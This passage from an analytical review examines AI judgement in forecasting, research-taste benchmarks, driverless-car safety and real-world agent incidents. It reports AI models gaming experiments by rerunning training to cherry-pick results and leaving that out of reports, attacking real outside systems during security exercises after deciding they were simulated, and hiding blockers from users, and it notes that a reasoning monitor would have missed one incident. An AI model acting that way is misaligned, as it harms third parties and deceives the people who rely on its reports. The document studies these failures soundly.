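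Using the market price is legitimate. A sensible forecaster should pay attention to what thousands of people with money at stake believe, and Cassi's review step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Recognizing when the market is wrong is harder, and ForecastBench offers few chances to show that skill because the price is already within five points of 0% or 100% on about half of its market questions.

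Some developers say their models can forecast as well as experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's account of a system that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

### Rare and one-off events

Good Judgment's Warren Hatch thinks people will keep an advantage where data is sparse and circumstances are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". The idea is plausible, since events with few precedents don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, but this is a problem for people as well as machines.

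The direct evidence for a human advantage is thin. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but an event with a 92% chance usually happens too, so one cut can't show that 100% was the better forecast. Rate decisions are also hardly one-off events, since they happen about eight times a year.

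More recently, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races in the November elections. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided, so the scores assume a Democratic win there, but the superforecasters would have led either way. About two fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where they gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. They also gave the winning Democrats in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan better odds than the market did. One correct view of the national mood could explain most of this lead, so the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests would. The comparison did not include an AI system.

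Metaculus's spring contest provides weak evidence in the same direction. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number, averaging 3.5 points, and worse on yes/no questions, averaging −2.5. But the contest had only 99 questions, and *FutureEval Spring Results* warns against reading much into the breakdown by question type.

Rare events are hard to use as a test because accurate and inaccurate forecasts of them get nearly the same score. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of five, but their expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse than that of a forecaster who correctly says 5%. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 500 independent questions. No contest between AI and people has included that many rare events. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026)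 makes a useful start by comparing political scientists' forecasts with those of three AI systems, but its expert forecasts cover only six events.

People may have a clearer advantage on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but were waiting for a new experiment. The Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome changes.

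Progress in AI has surprised both human and AI forecasters. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One miss proves little, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

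People and models often err together on more ordinary questions too. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that human and model errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks were positively correlated. Some overlap is inevitable, because events that nobody could have foreseen cause errors in both. The overlap still makes it harder for a person to be sure that combining their forecast with a model's will improve it. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

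## Can models tell which research ideas are worth pursuing?

Choosing a research idea is a kind of forecast, but it is harder to score than an election forecast because an idea that nobody tries never gets a result, and a good one may take years to show results. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste", which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Someone can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. For example, a chemist may study a worthless problem with excellent experiments. Most recent studies test only one or two of these skills, and models do much better on some than on others.

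### Designing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set the problem themselves and test how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. To separate this ability from programming skill, they split the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports back. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a model or a person. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

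The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published another task that they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score is its average error across the nine languages, which count equally. The pool has over a hundred times as much Mandarin as Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and which pages to throw away.

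For comparison, 24 experts attempted the tasks with the same Coder and limits, and at least two experts attempted each task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task serves as the baseline.

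The main measure compares how much processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours ÷ model's processor hours

The score used is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

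Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A Researcher with that multiplier would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies widely between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. The figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and then convert the result using Opus 5.0's record against the experts.

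The comparison favored people in some ways. It set their best attempt against the models' average over six runs, and an expert's run cost about $9,100, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. But the setup also suited the models. Scoring usually took under ten minutes and contained little noise, so a Researcher quickly learned whether an idea had worked. Kahneman and Klein expect people to develop sound intuitions under similar conditions, which frontier research seldom offers.

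The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, measured on a scale from the naive starting point to the expert's result, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because progress on a task usually slows down. If an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs 30 more for the rest, a model that ends at 90% has a multiplier of 0.25 and one that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so raising the final score by about a tenth quadruples the multiplier. The faster trend is good news for someone short of processor time, but it doesn't mean that the models' solutions are improving four or five times as fast as before.

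### Reading noisy results and inventing methods

The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 was weak at interpreting results. Training the same network twice with different random settings gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it. The model also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

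Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published parts, and a few altered one of those parts. None contained a part that was new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show that models are less creative than human researchers. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published parts, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% altered a part. Combining published parts well may simply be the most successful approach when researchers have only forty hours on one processor.

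Prime Intellect saw something similar when it had newer models compete at a research task with clear feedback and no internet access. The models differed in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, as people sometimes do. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes deep improvements from shallow ones and gives the example of Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's numbers during training. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and it cut the training time by 21%. Many people had been contributing ideas to the contest for months, so it is a much more demanding comparison than a single expert's 40 hours.

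### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from their own runs. A model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in that run and their scores, and predicted the next score. They measured each error relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the previous score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation makes an average below about 0.21 impossible. The trend in the best models' errors has now fallen halfway from 0.61 to 0.21. No people made the same predictions, so it is unclear whether an expert would do better or worse.

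Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) came closer to testing intuition in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs of published methods that had been tested on the same benchmark, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked models which method had scored higher. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 77.1% of the time after training on such pairs.

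The small model gave its answer immediately. A version trained to reason first was right only 71.35% of the time. This shows that a model can learn to make useful quick judgements about research ideas from examples with known results. It doesn't prove that reasoning did harm, because the two versions were trained differently. The task was easier than choosing a real project in one respect, because the pairs exclude near ties. Both methods in each pair had also already been good enough to publish.

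### Proposing what a field will do next

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) study in *IdeaTaste*. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had models search it and write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

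One comparison measures how much the proposals and human papers overlap in the earlier work they cite. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30, and they share 10, the two together cite 40 different papers, so their overlap is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The researchers find the closest human paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each human paper, average the overlaps in each direction, and combine the two averages. The other compares their ideas. One language model summarises each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judges which of these match. Rarer kinds of match count for more, so a shared plan counts for more than a shared motivation, which is much more common.

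On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is itself low, because it is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. In machine learning systems research, for example, human papers scored 20.8% on citations, while the models' proposals scored between 2.5% and 4.9%. Even when the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, they remained far below the human level.

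The models matched people's problems and motivations much more often than their approaches. In one case, a human paper and two proposals from the same model all addressed how a trained system can adapt to a changing environment without losing its earlier abilities. The human paper's method froze the system and trained a small addition to it. One proposal did roughly the same, and the other stored past observations and used them when making predictions.

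The second proposal counts as a miss, but it isn't obviously worse. Resemblance to next year's papers partly measures how well a model follows fashion, and a field's most valuable idea may be one that nobody in it has thought of. A researcher publishing in August 2026 could also respond to developments since January, while the models could search and cite only papers from before 2026. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of that year's papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older ones.

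To find out whether the unmatched proposals were any good, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which.

| | Overall rating (0 to 100) | Expected success (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without one | 49.0 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with a matching human paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
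| Proposals without one | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals without a human counterpart were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. The scores for expected success support this conclusion, since reviewers didn't mark human papers down for being unusual, and so a general dislike of novelty probably doesn't explain the lower scores for unusual proposals. The overall ratings are much weaker evidence, because proposals with a human counterpart scored only about one point higher than those without. In 86% of reviews of proposals, the reviewers guessed that the text was AI-generated, so the blinding mostly failed. Expected success is also only a prediction, and Zhong and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' ideas looked better than people's at first but lost some of that advantage once somebody carried them out.

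The results for individual models suggest that resemblance to human ideas is a poor measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but got the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. The quality gap in the reviews is therefore better evidence about taste than the 18%, and it is smaller. All six were cheap or open models, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

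In a smaller study, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models a project's goal and results and asked which of two directions it should take next. One came from the project authors' own plans and the other from a similar paper. In a project on training models to search medical papers, the authors planned to give the models tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let experts approve the models' decisions. Either choice would be sensible, and the study does not call disagreement with the authors' plan an error.

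The researchers asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders. Models chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, and the other direction both times in 15% to 36%. In the remaining cases, their choice changed with the order, which suggests that they had no real preference. In a pilot with ten people, 61% of choices agreed with the authors, but each person saw only one order, so the figures aren't comparable. People also disagree with one another about such choices.

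### Learning taste from citations

If nobody can say which idea was right, a model could instead be trained on what other researchers valued. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers was cited more often by later papers. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching the papers in each pair by field and approximate date. The models' only inputs were titles, abstracts and dates.

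For each pair, the model wrote out some reasoning and chose a paper, and it did this several times. Each attempt earned 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training program then compared each attempt with the others:

adjustment = (attempt's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. Training includes no explanation of what makes a paper influential, so the model has to find lines of reasoning that predict citations.

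Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% without this training. On papers from 2025, which were newer than any in the training pairs, Qwen's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Some of the weaker models' gains came from answering more consistently. The score depends partly on whether a model gives the same answer when the order of the two papers is swapped, and the smallest model started at 5%, far below chance, so it must have learned consistency as well as judgement.

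Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. The second model proposed several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The resulting ideas were judged to have more potential impact than other models' ideas. But this training rewards the ideas that the judge ranks highly, so the second model also learns any errors in how the judge ranks them.

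The answer therefore depends on whether citations measure quality. Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a standard of taste could come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But a citation is not quite a verdict, because researchers may cite a paper when they have used its data, when everyone else cites it, or when they think it is wrong. Trehan and Chopra point to earlier research which found that citation measures reflect authors' visibility, journal prestige and personal networks more than the quality of the work.

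Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, score papers on a "taste" index in which citations make up 29.5%, journal prestige 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries involved 10.1%. A paper would therefore lose marks for having a single author, however good its idea. To set these weights, they tried to predict each paper's journal prestige from its citations and the other five parts of the index, using 998 papers in quantum physics. The prediction explained only 17% of the variation. If citations and journal prestige were both good measures of quality, one would expect them to be more closely related.

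Hiding authors' names and matching papers by field and date removes some of this distortion from the training of Tong and colleagues' judge, but it can't remove the effect of topic. In one of their examples, the judge correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. That is a sound guess about how many people will want to read a paper, but it doesn't establish whether the paper's claims are true or would have been worth a year's work. The judge has learned to predict attention, whereas Mule and colleagues' model learned from measured results. Its 77% is therefore better evidence of discernment, although it covers only ideas that a benchmark can rank.

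### Carrying out whole projects

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test that combined everything except choosing the problem (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The target was a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a language model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes.

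Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training down, and it seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Fable's method achieved no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the good ones. In its notes, Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average by chance.

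Both models noted in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores, so this was worse than the carelessness about noise in TasteVal. A discerning researcher would have discounted those results. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly, although the method was known to work. So a lack of ideas can't explain all of the failure, and these models also had trouble carrying out an idea, or telling a bad idea from a good one that wasn't working yet.

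The target was hard, however. Owen and Bye chose a successful paper, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. They didn't give any group of people the same 3,000 hours, so the result shows that the models fell short of one good invention, but not how a typical researcher would have done.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) moved further away from fixed scores. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for experiments. One question concerned the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other how to notice when data in tables no longer resembles the training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would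 submissions to a leading conference. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began well, doing all the engineering and proposing hypotheses that the authors said resembled their own first approaches. This fits IdeaTaste, in which models also came up with the same problems as people more easily than the same solutions. But the agents then tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data and dropped them when they failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside a network, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

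The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike, failing to notice which mattered. They responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

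Two projects make a very small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Prejudice may have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it can't explain papers that exceeded the conference's page limit and drew large conclusions from tiny tests.

### Proofs of open problems

The evidence from mathematics seems much more favourable. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, and in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol settled nine open conjectures in geometry within weeks. A computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, so such results don't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

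Finding a proof almost certainly takes something like intuition. There are far too many possible next steps to try them all, so a model needs some sense of which look promising, much as AlphaGo's policy network picked out moves for its search to examine. But a finished proof doesn't show how good that sense was, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. To measure a model's mathematical intuition, researchers would have to count the dead ends or check how highly the model rated the successful approach before trying it. The evidence so far suggests a useful but rough sense of promise, since Sol ranked the conjectures better than chance but greatly overestimated how likely it was to succeed.

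The proofs are even weaker evidence about whether models can choose problems well. By the time the Clay Mathematics Institute drew up its list of Millennium Problems in 2000, mathematicians had spent decades, in one case well over a century, establishing why they mattered. Sol selected its own conjectures, but from questions mathematicians had already asked, and the researchers had told it to pick ones it could probably settle. Taste includes judging which problems are solvable, but it also includes asking questions that turn out to be worth a century of work, and nobody has yet tested whether a model can do the latter.

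### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their tasks, how much a model can learn along the way, and their measures of success.

| Study | Part of research taste | Feedback during the work | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designing experiments, interpreting results | A score, usually within minutes | Best of two or more experts under the same limits |
| Mule and colleagues | Predicting results | None | Measured benchmark scores |
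| Zhong and colleagues | Choosing problems and approaches | None | The next year's papers, and reviewers |
| Trehan and Chopra | Choosing a direction | None | The authors' own plans |
| Tong and colleagues | Judging papers, proposing ideas | None | Citations |
| Owen and Bye | Approach, experiments and interpretation | Scores from training runs | One successful invention |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Approach, experiments and interpretation | AI reviews and the agents' own tests | Opinion of the original authors |

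The same model can look better than experts or much worse, depending on the task, so differences between models can't fully explain the mixed results. Opus 4.8 wrote both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected, but in TasteVal it had a multiplier of 0.84, roughly level with the best experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to power agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. Public benchmarks measured each kind of behaviour, and the agents could train a model and get a score in about half an hour. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents.

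Feedback seems to explain a good part of this. In a small TasteVal experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, so models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell in about the same proportion. With only four tasks, chance could explain the drop. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores visible. Still, a drop is what one would expect if models depend on reliable feedback to tell which ideas are good.

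Feedback is only part of the explanation, because the models Epoch AI tested could score their own training runs and still failed. That test required an invention, whereas the winning entries in TasteVal, from both models and people, contained none. Models therefore look strongest when good research means combining known parts and checking the result quickly, and weaker when they must decide for themselves whether a disappointing result reflects a bad idea or a bad test.

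The studies also use different human standards. TasteVal compares models with experts who had the same 40 hours, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues compare them with the finished work of people who had as long as they needed. A human expert given six days and an unfamiliar question might hand in a poor paper too. Kirgis and colleagues also tested older models than Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1, which had a multiplier of about 1.7 in TasteVal, took Epoch AI's test, but it had probably seen the human paper, so its result is weak evidence of whether it can invent a method. Rerunning those tests with the newest models, and with people under the same limits, would show how much of the gap comes from taste.

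## Do models read situations well when they act in the world?

Systems in use meet situations that the tests described so far were not designed to cover. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security exercises. Its testing before release had given no warning. Anthropic explained in a September assessment that it had never tested the models on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

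Observation is also limited, because somebody has to notice a failure and decide to publish it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, after a search of about 141,000 test records. That search had missed a set of records containing a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. That is unusually thorough, but outsiders can't tell how many similar incidents other companies have missed or not disclosed.

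People's mistakes are also less likely to be recorded. Companies have to report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the US government, while a person who scrapes a bollard usually tells nobody. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 reported crashes of automated cars and estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Comparing all reported crashes of automated cars with police records of human crashes would therefore make the machines look much worse than they are.

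### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. The figure covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026 and includes crashes regardless of fault. The difference of 841 crashes implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 instead of 1,026, or roughly one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000.

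Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths. This figure is based on much smaller numbers, about 3 crashes instead of 58, so three more crashes would lower it to about 90%.

The independent evidence is older but supports the same conclusion. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, although their rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

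In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo said the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt.

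The crash figures and this failure are compatible. Most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, often because a driver was speeding, drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A machine that constantly monitors the road can avoid these crashes without understanding an unusual scene. Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians also had an advantage because they were consistent.

Mistakes in rare scenes hardly affect the average crash rate. If a car met a confusing scene once every 100,000 miles, misjudged half of these scenes, and injured someone in 1% of those misjudgements, that would add about 14 injury crashes over 270 million miles. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would then become 81%.

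The published figures count crashes, so they would have left out the freeway failures anyway. In March 2026, the human benchmarks Waymo used were also for surface streets, not freeways. The crash count leaves out other misjudgements too. The Verge Today (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and adds that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report. The figures also don't show how the cars would do in unfamiliar places, because the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026).

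Nobody seems to publish how often human drivers enter closed roads or obstruct ambulances, so it is hard to say whether Waymo's cars handle strange scenes worse than people do on average. But trying to drive around a police roadblock looks like a mistake few sober people would make. Waymo's cars also share software, so a mistake is less likely to be limited to one car than it is with human drivers. Several Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same closure.

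### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

Anthropic's incidents show that a model can have the evidence it needs and still misread its situation. In each exercise, the evaluators asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. They said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left it connected. Four models did harm in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

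In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new software. The model came across real websites, a real payment page and checks designed to keep out bots, but mostly described them as parts of an elaborate simulation. At one point it reasoned that doing this to the real repository would be wrong, then concluded that the repository was probably a copy.

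Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probably real, while the original model had clearly called the evidence real in only 1% of cases during the exercise. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But the original model called the evidence simulated in the other 72% of cases, so this difference doesn't explain most of the gap.

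In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. One experiment shows why it revised that explanation in September. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to settle on its plan, with stronger signs that the library was real. The share of runs in which the model said the library might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went beyond the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. In one run it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". The model abandoned that approach only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

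The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible effects on the real world as it went on. When researchers interrupted it shortly after it had chosen its plan, it acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero. A reminder of which systems were off limits stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came just before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

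Some scepticism about signs of reality was reasonable at first, because the evaluators had given the model false information and security exercises are nearly always simulated. But the model showed poor judgement in giving so little weight to the harm it could do if it was wrong. When asked for the probability that its target was real, it gave 5%. When asked why it was then continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. Under the rule for when to abstain, someone who is 95% sure should go ahead only if the harm from being wrong is less than 19 times the benefit of being right. Here the benefit was a solved exercise, and the possible harm was to strangers.

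An internal research model did better in one respect, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. But it judged the results unevenly, counting 31% of them as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy counted 66%. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and attacked several outside systems. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. Stopping was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

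Pressure to finish seems to explain some of this. The model's assigned target had gone offline partway through, and nobody had given the model a way to abandon the task. When Anthropic gave it a way out and promised no penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. It assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared the fictional target's name and could be reached from the exercise. A shared name is poor evidence of permission, but the model almost never questioned this inference. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

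Nobody has put people through the same exercise, so it is unclear how much better they would do. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence seems, regardless of its quality, and this fits these models well. Once a model had concluded that everything was simulated, it could explain almost any new evidence that way. Anthropic also found that one of its new automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

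Newer models behave better in Anthropic's imitation of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did this only after describing the environment as simulated, which this time was correct. A model's behaviour in a test it has recognised reveals little about how it would act outside one. This problem may be growing. According to OpenAI's summary of its own tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

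### Obstacles that agents leave out

Most software agents do ordinary office work, where a misjudgement is less dramatic and easier to overlook. Models have become better at avoiding harmful actions there too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to take actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a further drop in improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention a problem that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

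An agent that doesn't mention a missing file may not have seen that the file matters, which would be a failure of discernment, or it may have seen this and kept quiet, which would be a failure of honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the test "Blocker Deception", which implies a failure of honesty. The omissions also became much rarer after OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This supports the same reading, because instructions would probably not help so much if the models couldn't recognise an obstacle.

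The cause makes little difference to the person relying on the work. A report that doesn't mention the missing file looks the same as a report on a finished job, so the person doesn't know what to check.

Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained about its judgement more broadly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. However, people with a complaint have more reason to comment online, so these comments do not show how often the model misunderstands an ordinary request.

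### Planners and doctors

Judgement in professional work is harder to evaluate in one way, because a bad decision often doesn't cause a crash or break-in that would expose it. Researchers then rely on experts' opinions, and knowing that they are grading a machine can affect the grades experts give.

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models on 405 planning scenarios based on professional examinations and university courses in China and the United States. A panel of five planning academics and practising planners found that the answers lacked "practical wisdom", the ability to judge well in particular circumstances. In one scenario, a request to relax the building rules brought neighbourhood character into conflict with the need for affordable housing. Models typically listed every consideration and concluded that the decision should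 balance everyone's interests, without making the recommendation a planner would have to make.

That is a recognisable fault, but the benchmark uses a different kind of question for each supposed level of thinking, so its scores are weak evidence that models generally lack practical wisdom.

| Level | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% |
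| Understand | Pick all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Answer questions about a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Judge whether a statement is true | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues regard the last level as the most direct test of practical wisdom. Yet one question at that level describes a city with several loosely connected centres and asks for the name of the theory, the "multiple nuclei model". Someone who has forgotten the name could still be an excellent planner. The high score for analysis is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right.

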